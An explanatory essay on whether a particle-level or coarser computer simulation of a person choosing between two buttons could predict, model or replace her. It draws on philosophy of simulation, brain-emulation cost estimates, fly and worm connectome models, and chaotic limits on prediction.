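# Using a simulation in place of an agent to predict what the agent will do

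## The question and the example used throughout

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, how a system changes over time. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists brought the method into science just after the Second World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) lists later uses in fields ranging from astrophysics and climate science to economics and medicine. The system is usually something like a storm, a galaxy or a population, but it could in principle be a single agent, meaning a creature with a body that acts on its surroundings. If a computer tracked the agent's physical particles closely enough, the result would be enough to determine what the agent would do. Philosophers can then ask whether the simulation could replace the agent as a source of predictions, as an object of study, or entirely.

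### Ada and the two buttons

Ada stands in a room, facing a red button and a green button on the wall. A computer elsewhere holds a particle-level simulation of her and the room. The simulation's state lists the particles that make up Ada, the air, the walls and the buttons, and its rules are physical laws. Which button will she press in the next ten seconds? Someone runs the simulation to the end of the ten seconds, examines the final state and writes down "green". Ada then presses the green button.

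The set-up resembles, on a smaller scale, two other thought experiments. Laplace imagined an intellect that computes the future from the state of every particle, and Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who predict human behavior from physics alone.

No line of the program that simulates Ada mentions buttons or choices, so if it outputs "green", that isn't because someone wrote a rule about pressing green. Like a simulation of a galaxy, it uses equations of physics to move everything in it. In what social scientists call an agent-based simulation, the programmer instead gives each individual its own rules of behaviour. In 1971, for example, Thomas Schelling gave each coloured square on a chessboard a preference for neighbours of its own colour, and even mild preferences produced fully segregated boards.

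### What counts as a simulation of Ada

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential two-stage definition of simulation. A physical computing device provides a "core simulation" of an object or process B if it produces, through a process in time, solutions to a computational model that correctly represents B. If the model also correctly represents the structure of a real system R, the device simulates R with respect to B.

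In the example, B is the pressing and R is Ada in her room. Suppose a second computer holds only a table of the buttons Ada pressed last month and a rule that picks the more frequent colour. It too gives "green". It could loosely count as a simulation of the pressing, but not of Ada, because nothing in it corresponds to her hand, her eyes or her brain. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) explains that what Humphreys calls a "full simulation" adds a representation of the core simulation's results. The core simulation of Ada produces an enormous list of coordinates, and somebody still has to work out from it which colour she presses.

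Ramón Alvarado proposed a rival definition in 2023 that drops the word "correctly". It requires only that the computing devices produce intelligible solutions to an abstraction that someone designed, or supposed, to mimic another system. If Ada presses red, the computer ran a failed simulation of her choice by Alvarado's definition, but no simulation of it by Humphreys's. Alvarado's definition suits the present question better, because under Humphreys's nobody could tell whether the computer was simulating Ada's choice until she had made it. Humphreys's separation of the behaviour from the system that produces it is still worth keeping.

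Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, finds two traditions in sixty years of definitions of simulation. One treats simulation as a technique for solving equations that are hard to handle by other methods, and the other treats it as a way of describing how a target behaves. If a simulation of Ada gave a false "green", people in the first tradition would look for the fault in the machine, such as in its speed, memory or architecture. People in the second would ask whether the designers had described Ada properly. Either group could be right about a given failure.

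### Reasoning by stand-in

A target is the part or aspect of the world that a representation is about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016). Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich report that philosophers disagree about whether a simulation's target is a prepared description of data, the object or event itself, or a single causal factor that the simulation isolates. In Ada's case, these would be a scan of her body, Ada herself, and perhaps her liking for green. The choice matters because a simulation could match a bad scan perfectly and still misrepresent Ada. The target here is Ada, with her body, in that room, for those ten seconds.

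A stand-in is something people study in place of a target to answer a stated question about the target. *Are We Sims?* (Beisbart 2014) describes modelling in general as this kind of detour, as when engineers study a scale model of a car and apply the results to the car. According to *Models and Representation* (Frigg and Nguyen 2017), Chris Swoyer coined the term "surrogative reasoning" for this in 1991. One of his illustrations, reprinted in *Interactive Hypotheses* (Redmond and Lopez-Orellana 2023), is ordinary measurement, in which people use numbers to represent the lengths of objects, calculate with the numbers, and translate the answer into a conclusion about the objects.

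R. I. G. Hughes divided this reasoning into denotation, demonstration and interpretation in *Models and Representation* (1997), an earlier paper with the same title as Frigg and Nguyen's. In denotation, the first step, the user lets elements of the model stand for elements of the world. One block of entries in the computer's memory denotes the particles of Ada's right forefinger, and another denotes the particles of the green button.

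Next the user demonstrates something in the model by running the program. After ten simulated seconds, the coordinates in the finger block lie right against those in the button block, and the button block has shifted a few millimetres towards the wall. This result is only about the model. The user then interprets it as a claim about the target, namely that Ada will press green.

Hughes offered his three activities as a helpful way to examine a model, not as a definition of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for saying little about what interpreting a result involves. The gap does little harm in astronomy, because a position in the model can be read directly as the position of a planet. It does more harm with Ada, because the model gives facts about particles, which have to be interpreted to answer a question about an action.

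Beisbart makes the conditions for a successful prediction more exact. Let c₁ and c₂ be successive states of the computer. A map φ takes each computer state to a state of the model, and a second map ψ takes each model state to a class of target states. It has to be a class because the model omits features of the target, so that many slightly different conditions of Ada fit the same model state. For the prediction to work, both maps must preserve the order of events:

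- in the model, φ(c₂) follows φ(c₁);
- in the target, a state in the class ψ(φ(c₂)) follows a state in the class ψ(φ(c₁)).

Beisbart restricts the argument to deterministic simulations of deterministic targets. Even with this restriction, preserving the order is not quite enough for Ada's case. If the final class contained some states in which she presses green and others in which she presses red, the maps could satisfy both conditions and still leave the question unanswered.

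### Four claims about one correct prediction

When Ada presses green as forecast, it is easy to run together four claims:

- The simulation predicts what she does.
- The simulation is a model of her.
- Researchers may study the simulation in her place.
- The simulation replaces her.

Her press supports the claim about prediction. It leaves the rest open, for different reasons.

The simulation might predict Ada without being a model of her. Suppose a film studio generated the file to depict an imaginary woman in an imaginary room. A gambler with access to the machine notices that its output matches Ada's choices day after day, and begins to bet on it. He predicts her well, but nobody meant the entries to denote Ada's particles, and he pays attention only to the colour at the end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* has a similar case, in which someone writes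 down an equation that happens to fit how water temperature affects the breeding of a fish in Colorado's mountain streams. It seems wrong to many philosophers to say that the equation represents the fish if no one ever uses it that way. Likewise, two laptops of the same make closely resemble each other, but neither is a model of the other.

Bas van Fraassen concludes that, in general, a thing represents only insofar as someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something. On that view, the gambler could turn the file into a model of Ada by taking its entries to stand for her. Otávio Bueno and Steven French reply that the match matters, since without some shared structure the successful use of models "would be nothing short of a miracle". The two positions can be reconciled: shared structure would explain why the gambler keeps winning, and the gambler's use of the file determines whom it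 is about. But use alone achieves very little. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if a diner stipulates that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the stipulation teaches the diner nothing about Madagascar. A salt shaker could likewise represent Ada, but it would not help the gambler with the buttons.

Studying the simulation in Ada's place means using it to answer further questions, such as why she pressed green, whether she would have pressed red if the red button had been nearer, and whether she favours green in general. The run that gave "green" produced what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation calls a point prediction, which the entry distinguishes from predictions about ranges and about the tendencies of a whole system. To learn about Ada's tendencies, a researcher would need many runs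 from different starting states, because a correct prediction from one starting state does not guarantee correct predictions from the others.

Questions about why she pressed green raise a further difficulty, because the researcher has to choose what to examine. In an ordinary computer, as Beisbart points out, the immediate causes of a register's state are a few other registers together with the stored program, and the stored program has no counterpart in the target. Someone who probed the circuits to find out why Ada chose green would find additions and transfers of data. Examining the simulated particles is more promising, provided that the model gets Ada's structure right as well as her choice. A good stand-in for one question may therefore be a poor one for the next. (Philosophers also dispute whether such a study amounts to an experiment.)

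Ada's press gives the least support to the claim that the simulation replaces her. If the green button opens a door, the simulated press leaves that door shut. An engineer could wire the computer to the lock so that it did one of Ada's jobs, but there is presumably more to Ada than opening doors. For example, she has experiences. Beisbart argues that even a very accurate simulation of a brain gives no good reason to think the computer is conscious, because the computer matches the brain in its overall states and their order, but its parts interact quite differently from the brain's. He is arguing against Nick Bostrom, whose simulation argument concludes that, on certain assumptions, people probably live in a computer simulation.

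Beisbart's conclusion is limited. He considers only simulations on general-purpose computers. He grants for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on the material of the brain, and he allows that there may be other reasons to think computers are conscious. He does not show that a simulated Ada would feel nothing. If he is right, though, correctly predicting that Ada would press green does not establish that the computer is conscious as she is.

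A model also doesn't have to be close to a duplicate to be useful. Frigg and Nguyen recall satires by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the country and the map falls out of use. They conclude that representations need not be copies. A table of Ada's past presses may be all a gambler wants, though it is far from a duplicate of Ada.

### What "well enough" takes for granted

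The example stipulates that the computer tracks the particles well enough to determine what Ada would do. Nobody has built such a simulation, and "well enough" does not specify how anyone would achieve or recognise success. The stipulation is useful because the claims about modelling, study and replacement remain unsettled even if the prediction is granted. But it also leaves out most of the work involved in simulation. In the broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, simulation includes choosing a model, implementing it, interpreting its output and justifying the inferences that people draw. The same entry quotes Eric Winsberg's warning that the results of simulations "are not automatically reliable".

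Somebody first has to decide what the list of particles contains, how precisely it gives their positions, and what it can leave out without changing the colour of the button.

Then somebody has to obtain the starting state, a complete description of Ada and the room at one moment, and run the program forward fast enough for the forecast to arrive before the press. Durán cites a run in which Japan's K computer, with 82,944 processors, took about 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.73 billion artificial nerve cells. At that rate, simulating Ada's ten seconds would take more than six and a half hours, and that run simulated nerve cells, which are far coarser units than particles.

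A run of the simulation ends with a set of coordinates, so the user also needs a readout, a rule that turns the simulation's state into an answer such as "she presses green". The rule has to cover awkward cases, like a finger that rests on the button without pushing it in, or a sleeve that catches on the red one. To find out what Ada believed or intended, the user needs another rule, and it is much less obvious what would make that rule correct.

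Anyone who relies on the forecast before Ada moves also needs some justification for trusting it, but no person could follow all the steps of the calculation.

To test the forecast, we compare it with what Ada does. One correct forecast of "green" is weak evidence, because a coin toss would be right half the time. More trials would help, as long as nobody tells Ada the forecast while she can still press red.

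## How much detail the simulation must keep

Simulations range from the particle-level simulation of Ada, which keeps the most detail, to the table of the buttons she pressed last month, which keeps the least. Most working simulations fall in between, because their builders leave out whatever they expect not to affect the answer. The details they can safely leave out depend on the question they are asking.

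### Fidelity depends on the question

Whether a simulation of Ada is faithful depends on what it is for. It could correctly predict the colour of the button she presses but be completely wrong about the muscles she uses. The user also has to choose a tolerance, which is the amount of error they will accept. If the simulated Ada presses after 4.1 seconds and the real one after 4.4, the simulation is accurate enough for someone who needs the time to the nearest second, but not to the nearest tenth.

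Fidelity also depends on the conditions and on how long the simulation must stay accurate. A simulation that works for a rested Ada in a quiet room may fail if she hasn't slept or if a fire alarm goes off. For ten seconds, a simulation could probably ignore the slow changes in Ada's brain that store new memories, but over a year those changes might turn her against green.

Research on *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 nerve cells, suggests how much the time span of a prediction matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a project in which Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's nerve activity from its recent activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in those results continues, extending the predictions to about two minutes would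 take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Some researchers also want a simulation to reach the right results through the same internal causes as the agent. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying brains in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define a "simulation" as something that mimics a system's outward results, and an "emulation" as something that also mimics its internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation is still a simulation in the ordinary sense, but it has to match more of the target.

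### A test for discarding detail

Let x be a complete description of Ada and the room at one moment, and let f be the rule that gives the description one step later. A coarse-graining, c, maps many complete descriptions to the same less detailed one. It might replace the positions of all the air molecules with a temperature and a pressure. The coarse simulation has its own rule, g, which works only on the less detailed descriptions.

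There are now two ways to reach a coarse description of the next moment. One is to run the detailed simulation for a step and discard detail afterwards, which gives c(f(x)). The other is to discard the detail first and then run the coarse simulation, which gives g(c(x)). The coarse simulation keeps enough detail if the two agree closely enough:

c(f(x)) ≈ g(c(x)) for every relevant state x.

The tolerance determines what counts as close enough. The relevant states are those that could come up under the conditions and within the time span the user cares about. Air in a quiet room passes the test very well, so an engineer can predict a draught without following any molecules. But agreement at each step does not guarantee agreement after ten seconds, because small mismatches can grow.

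The equation is not sufficient by itself. If a programmer merges every possible state of Ada and the room into one coarse state, the rule that this state always continues satisfies the equation but predicts nothing about what Ada will do. So, as with Beisbart's maps, no coarse state may include both cases where Ada presses green and cases where she presses red.

The test also shows when no coarse rule could work. If two detailed states have the same coarse description but one leads to green and the other to red, any choice of g receives the same input for both. It must then give the same output for both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

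The same reasoning applies when the rules involve chance. Suppose Ada stands still facing the buttons in two detailed states, a₁ and a₂. These differ only in the amount of some chemical at certain junctions between her nerve cells, and a coarse-graining merges them into a single state, A. In a third state, B, her arm has started to move. At each step, she either moves to B or stays in her current state.

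If Ada passes to B with probability 0.2 from both a₁ and a₂, merging the two states into A loses nothing, because the coarse rule "from A, pass to B with probability 0.2" is correct whichever state she is in. Mathematicians call a system "lumpable" when its states can be merged in this way.

Now suppose that she passes to B with probability 0.6 from a₂. The right forecast is 0.2 or 0.6, depending on a detail that the coarse simulation has thrown away. Taking an average helps less than one might expect. Imagine 100 runs, of which 50 start in a₁ and 50 in a₂:

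| Step | Runs still in a₁ | Runs still in a₂ | Runs that pass to B | Share that pass to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 0.33 |

A coarse rule with a probability of 0.4 gets the total right at the first step, though it is wrong about every individual run. At the second step, it gets the total wrong too. The longer Ada has stood still, the more likely she was in a₁ all along, so a good forecast depends on how long she has been in A. But someone who only wants to know whether she will ever move can still merge the states, because she eventually moves from either one.

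Sandberg and Bostrom give a related definition in a footnote. One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, its states and outputs stay within a tolerance of the other's. They point out that no simulation of a chaotic system would meet this definition for long, because tiny differences at the start eventually become large, and that even three connected neurons can be chaotic. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the random noise in the brain itself. The simulation would then follow a course that the original could have taken.

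That standard may suit someone studying how Ada makes choices, but it's less useful for predicting which button she presses today. If she is equally inclined to press red or green, a simulation could meet the softer standard by pressing red, as she might have done, even though she presses green.

### Where a cut-off might lie

Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for cases in which large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale detail, because the two operate on very different scales of size, time or energy. A programmer, for instance, can predict the results of a computer's logical operations without following the electric currents. A turbulent fluid has no such gap between scales, so predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones.

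Their roadmap assumes that the brain has at least one such cut-off between atoms and the whole organ, and they accept that emulating a brain would be infeasible without one. They also cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht, in which stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions. That result suggests that a modeller shouldn't lump neurons together, but it doesn't show whether the modeller can ignore the molecules inside each neuron.

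A simulation can also use more detail in some places than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation describes sub-grid modelling, in which climate scientists replace processes too small or complex for their models with simpler mathematical descriptions. In other simulations, the programmer first runs a detailed model of a small region, then passes a summary of the results to a coarser model of the whole. This second technique fails when the scales strongly affect each other. A programmer could probably treat Ada's thigh bone as a rigid rod while simulating her brain in much more detail, since what happens inside the bone is unlikely to affect her choice in ten seconds.

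### The levels and their costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a human brain at eleven levels of detail. The table gives six of them. The last column converts their figures into the time needed to simulate Ada's ten seconds on a computer performing 10¹⁸ calculations a second, roughly the speed of today's fastest supercomputers.

| What the simulation tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per simulated second | Time for ten seconds |
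|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 0.01 seconds |
| Individual neurons, their firing and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10 seconds |
| Electrical state of small compartments within neurons | 10,000 | 10²² | 28 hours |
| Concentrations of small molecules in those compartments | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| Position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁸ years |
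| Quantum states of atoms | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

Sandberg and Bostrom describe these as order-of-magnitude figures and "quite debatable", but a newer estimate for the mouse agrees with them fairly well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for individual neurons implies about 10¹⁵, if the amount of computation depends on the number of connections. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory is now a tighter limit than speed. A single modern graphics processor can calculate fast enough for the mouse, but the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has at most 288 gigabytes.

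The table covers only the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body and its surroundings to add little computation, because coarse models of muscles, light and sound would be enough. They estimate about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for a body and several times that for a convincing environment. A particle-level simulation doesn't allow this simplification, because it models the plaster on the wall in as much detail as Ada's brain.

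In an informal poll of expert opinion at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap, participants generally favoured a level of detail between individual neurons and concentrations of small molecules. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought at least the first emulations might need details of how proteins combine and where they lie in the cell. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues write that it is still unresolved which biological details are necessary.

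### What each level could miss about Ada

A rule of conduct, such as "Ada picks green two times in three", takes almost no computation to run. But it depends on conditions staying the same. If all her past presses took place in an ordinary room, they don't show what she would do if there were a wasp on the green button.

A simulation of Ada's neurons and their connections could predict how she would respond to the wasp, as long as it also included her eyes and the wasp. But it might make the same prediction whether or not she was hungry or in a bad mood. Brains use hormones and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond, and a wiring diagram doesn't show their current levels. Even in a worm, wiring is an imperfect guide to where signals go. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the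 worm's head by activating neurons with light and recording the response. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because some of them bypass synapses, the junctions between neurons.

Tracking the concentrations of molecules would let the simulation include the chemistry of hunger. But a concentration is an average, so it leaves out chance events. For example, whether a signal crosses a particular synapse is partly random. These events presumably cancel out in most situations, but if Ada is undecided, a few of them could determine her choice.

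A particle-level simulation leaves out nothing physical inside its boundary, except whatever its laws simplify. Sandberg and Bostrom think a full quantum simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough even if the mind depends on quantum effects, but is probably far more detailed than anyone needs, since psychology seems to depend on larger structures. The simulation could still miss things outside its boundary. For example, if it stops at the walls of the room, it leaves out a colleague in the corridor who is about to knock on the door.

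The builders also need to know different things at different levels. At the lower levels, they need a huge amount of simple information, such as the type and position of each molecule, but the rules are well understood. A model of Ada's mind in terms of beliefs and habits would contain far less information, but it would require a theory of how beliefs and habits work.

### Evidence from simulated nervous systems

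In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published a study of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with a different combination of connection strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

Many of the circuit's details can vary without changing its rhythm, much like a₁ and a₂ when both have a probability of 0.2. A simulation that only has to predict the rhythm may therefore be able to leave them out. But a modeller also cannot infer the details from the rhythm. Two circuits that match in ordinary conditions might respond differently to heat or to a drug, so a model fitted to the rhythm could be the wrong one. The same difficulty arises for whole brains, where recordings of activity are often not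 enough to determine a model's parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for experiments that disturb particular neurons and measure the effects.

Two living worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, although their neurons touch in much the same places. Worms still behave similarly enough for biologists to speak of typical worm behaviour.

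Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a member of the species from one that behaves like a particular individual. Predicting Ada's choice requires the second kind. Her choice between two buttons closely resembles a fruit fly's choice between turning left and right. Even genetically identical flies have individual turning preferences that persist for days. A simulation of a generic fly could therefore walk and feed convincingly without helping to predict which way a given fly will turn.

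The most informative test of wiring so far comes from flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of over 127,400 neurons in the adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 50 million connections copied from a map of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers classed each neuron as exciting or inhibiting others based on the chemical it probably releases.

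The researchers fitted only one free parameter, which set how strongly any synapse affects the next neuron. They adjusted it until stimulating the fly's sugar sensors at 100 signals a second made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The simulation left out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of neuromodulators, and its neurons stayed silent unless stimulated.

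Shiu's team then compared the simulation's predictions with imaging of real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons. The simulation was correct in 91 per cent of 164 cases. It also predicted that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which was a new finding. These figures come from a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu.

The result is strong evidence that a simulation can leave out a great deal of detail and still answer some questions, but the questions tested were narrow. Most of the tests concerned feeding and the grooming of antennae, two behaviours whose circuits biologists already knew well, and the team had tuned the simulation's one free parameter on feeding. The 91 per cent figure therefore does not measure how accurately the simulation predicts a fly's behaviour in general.

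Another fly simulation suggests which details matter. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the visual system and trained the model to detect motion, while keeping its connections as they are in the anatomical map. Its success depended strongly on having the right connections and on knowing which of them excite and which inhibit. Cowley and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the courtship behaviour of male flies, using only 23 units to represent the types of neuron that link the eyes to the central brain. The correlation between those units and recordings from real flies was 35 per cent, so a model can evidently learn behaviour without closely matching the neural activity behind it.

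None of these three simulations included a body, but Ada has one, and what she sees depends on how she moves. Researchers have built several simulated animals in which the nervous system controls a body and receives signals back from it. In 2024 Liu and colleagues produced a simulated zebrafish larva with seven body segments and two cameras for eyes. They based its control system on recordings of 3,070 neurons from 12 fish, with each unit representing a population of similar neurons. The simulated fish could hold its position in moving water by sight, as could a robot the team built to the same design, so this one behaviour could be simulated without modelling individual neurons.

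Leo Kozachkov of Brown University and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon included a type of cell that most simulations omit. Their virtual zebrafish has a simulated body in simulated water, and its artificial neural network represents both neurons and astrocytes, another type of brain cell. Schrafft reports in *Embodied AI*, a Brown University news article, that the fish learned to swim against a current without previous training and that its behaviour matches neural recordings of real larvae. Kozachkov calls the results "a really strong argument" that understanding brains requires building them and giving them bodies. The article gives no measure of how close the match is and doesn't compare the model with a version that lacks astrocytes, so it is hard to tell whether the extra cells made a difference.

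### The virtual fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed success criteria, so that people could check such claims against a specific goal.

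Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The engineers joined Shiu's brain simulation and Lappalainen's model of the visual system to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals from the body to the brain, read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has more than 1,000), and moved the body accordingly. The engineers set by hand how much a neuron's activity affected movements such as turning speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual signals had so little effect on the virtual fly's behaviour that the company describes them as somewhat "decorative".

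Critics doubted that the simulated brain had much to do with the fly's walking. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and this "digital sphinx" walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to the body this way. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

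The sphinx casts serious doubt on lifelike walking as evidence of a faithful brain simulation, but less on grooming and feeding. The virtual fly grooms only if signals travel from its antennae through the simulated brain to neurons known to trigger grooming, and Shiu's team had tested that pathway before anyone connected the simulated brain to a virtual body.

Someone who simulates Ada could make the same mistake. If programmers attached an arm controller trained on films of her pressing buttons, a natural-looking press would be no evidence that they had captured her brain in enough detail. Benjamin Cowley, who led the courtship study, suggests asking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. The programmers could scramble the connections in Ada's simulated brain and repeat the forecasts. If the forecasts were just as good, the detail in those connections was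 not contributing to them.

### Whether more detail is always better

A modeller should not always include more detail, even when it is possible to do so. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener made this point jokingly in a 1945 paper on models in science, where they remarked that the best material model for a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. They also argued that anyone who could fully understand a model as complex as the universe would not need it, because he could understand the universe directly.

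The remark works well against someone who wants a model in order to understand cats. It works less well against someone who wants a forecast. The same cat can't be run ahead of itself, or returned to an earlier moment and tried again with the red button nearer. A simulation of Ada could in principle do both, even if it were as complicated as she is. (Another woman, however similar to Ada in general, would be a poor guide to which button Ada presses.)

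A related difficulty is Bonini's paradox, named after Charles Bonini, who simulated a business firm in the early 1960s. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself. In the extreme case, a particle-level simulation of Ada might give the right colour every time without helping its users understand why she likes green. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could know all of the brain's components and their interactions without learning how these produce intelligence, and think that person could still build an emulation. So Bonini's paradox counts against using the most detailed simulation to explain Ada, but not against using it to predict her.

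Each detail added to a simulation used for prediction brings quantities that somebody has to measure. OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, began in 2011 and includes models of the channels that carry electric current into and out of cells. Researchers have direct electrical recordings for only a few of these channels, so the project infers other values from related channels in other species. A newer worm simulation, BAAIWorm, represents 136 neurons in great detail, but its builders checked only five of them against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. Zanichelli and colleagues consider BAAIWorm a significant advance, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards a chemical, but much of its detail is informed guesswork.

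Bad measurements can make a detailed model worse than a coarse one. In the earlier example, Ada starts to move with probability 0.2 from a₁ and 0.6 from a₂. If she is equally likely to be in either state, the coarse forecast of 0.4 is always off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. A detailed simulation relies on an instrument to identify her state, and the instrument is wrong in a fraction q of cases. The detailed forecast has no error when the instrument is right, but is off by 0.4 when it is wrong, which gives a squared error of 0.16. Its average squared error is therefore 0.16q, which exceeds 0.04 when the instrument is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

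A forecaster who knew how often the instrument failed could allow for it by moving each forecast part of the way back towards 0.4. The extra detail would then do no harm on average, though it might not help much. Detail does harm when the forecaster treats a guess as a measurement, which is easier to do in a model with thousands of parameters than in a model with one.

A detailed model can also help show which details are unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a reference model at the highest resolution possible and then simplifying it until the behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could record the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same individual and find out which of these a faithful simulation needs. A modeller could then omit from Ada's simulation whatever turns out not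 to matter in a fly, but it would be risky to assume that it doesn't matter in people either.

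## Setting the starting state and running the simulation

Once the builders have chosen a level of detail, they have to obtain a starting state at that level and then run the program.

### What the starting state must contain

In classical physics, the starting state must include each particle's velocity as well as its position. That takes six numbers per particle, three for position and three for velocity. A still picture of Ada's hand halfway between the buttons would show where the hand is, but not which button it is moving toward.

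Quantum physics replaces positions and velocities with a quantum state, from which physicists can calculate the probability of every possible measurement result. Particles can also be entangled, which means that their joint state includes correlations that separate descriptions of each particle would miss, so the number of values needed to describe them grows very quickly as particles are added. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two basic states. Describing ten qubits together takes 2¹⁰ numbers, or about a thousand, and describing forty takes about a trillion.

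Even without entanglement, the list is enormous. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) puts the number of independent quantities in an observer and a piece of laboratory apparatus at about 10²⁸. A scanner would also have to capture them all at the same moment. If it took a second to pass from Ada's head to her feet, the scan would combine the state of her head with the state of her feet a second later.

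The description has to cover her surroundings as well as her body, including things outside the room. A strictly complete forecast of the next ten seconds would need the state of everything within three million kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. In practice, the builders would draw a boundary around the room and specify what crosses it, such as daylight, heat and traffic noise. They could measure some of these in advance and hold others constant, but they would have to guess the rest, including whether anyone will knock on the door.

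### How small errors grow

Suppose a scan places a molecule wrongly by a small distance d, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to D. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. After a time t, the error is

d · exp(t/τ),

where τ is the time it takes an error to grow about 2.7 times. (Physicists call 1/τ the largest Lyapunov exponent.) The forecast lasts until the error reaches D, which happens after a time

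T = τ · ln(D/d).

If τ is one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and the starting error d is ten billion times smaller than the tolerated error D, the forecast lasts about 23 picoseconds. Each millionfold improvement in the scanner's precision would add only about 14 picoseconds. For the forecast to last ten seconds, D/d would need to have more than four trillion digits.

τ is even shorter for water. *FlashMD* (2025), a paper on using neural networks to simulate molecules, gives 0.137 picoseconds for liquid water at about 27 °C. With that value, the 23 picoseconds shrink to about 3.2 and the extra 14 to about 1.9. The value comes from a computer simulation, because nobody can prepare two real samples of water that differ by one part in ten billion and watch them diverge. The value also wouldn't hold for every material. In the dense fluids simulated in *Lyapunov Exponent and the Solid-Fluid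 Phase Transition*, errors grew fastest near the point where the solid turns into a fluid.

Quantum physics limits how small d can be. According to a formula Tegmark uses, the position of a water molecule at body temperature is uncertain by at least about 0.01 nanometres, roughly a thirtieth of the molecule's width. If d is that uncertainty and D is the molecule's width, a forecast for water lasts about half a picosecond. This calculation is crude because it puts a quantum uncertainty into a formula for classical errors. A proper quantum simulation would instead give each molecule a spreading range of possible positions. Either way, nobody could predict where a particular molecule in Ada's brain will be when she presses the button.

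### Why Ada may be easier to predict than her molecules

Errors about individual molecules often don't matter, partly because they start out local. In *Lyapunov instability and collective tangent space dynamics of fluids*, Posch and Forster show that the fastest-growing disturbance in a simulated fluid occupies only a small region, even in a fluid with a great many particles. The slowest-growing disturbances were long waves in fluids of hard particles, but they couldn't find such waves in fluids of softer particles. A τ of 137 femtoseconds therefore measures how quickly a simulation becomes wrong about which molecules collide. In 23 picoseconds, sound travels only about 35 nanometres through water, a tiny fraction of the width of a nerve cell.

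Ten seconds is long enough for disturbances to spread much further, but many different particle histories still end in the same act. Ada's finger might land on the left or right side of the green button, a little sooner or later, and the air around her might swirl differently. If all the histories compatible with the scan end with the green button pushed in, that is enough to forecast "green".

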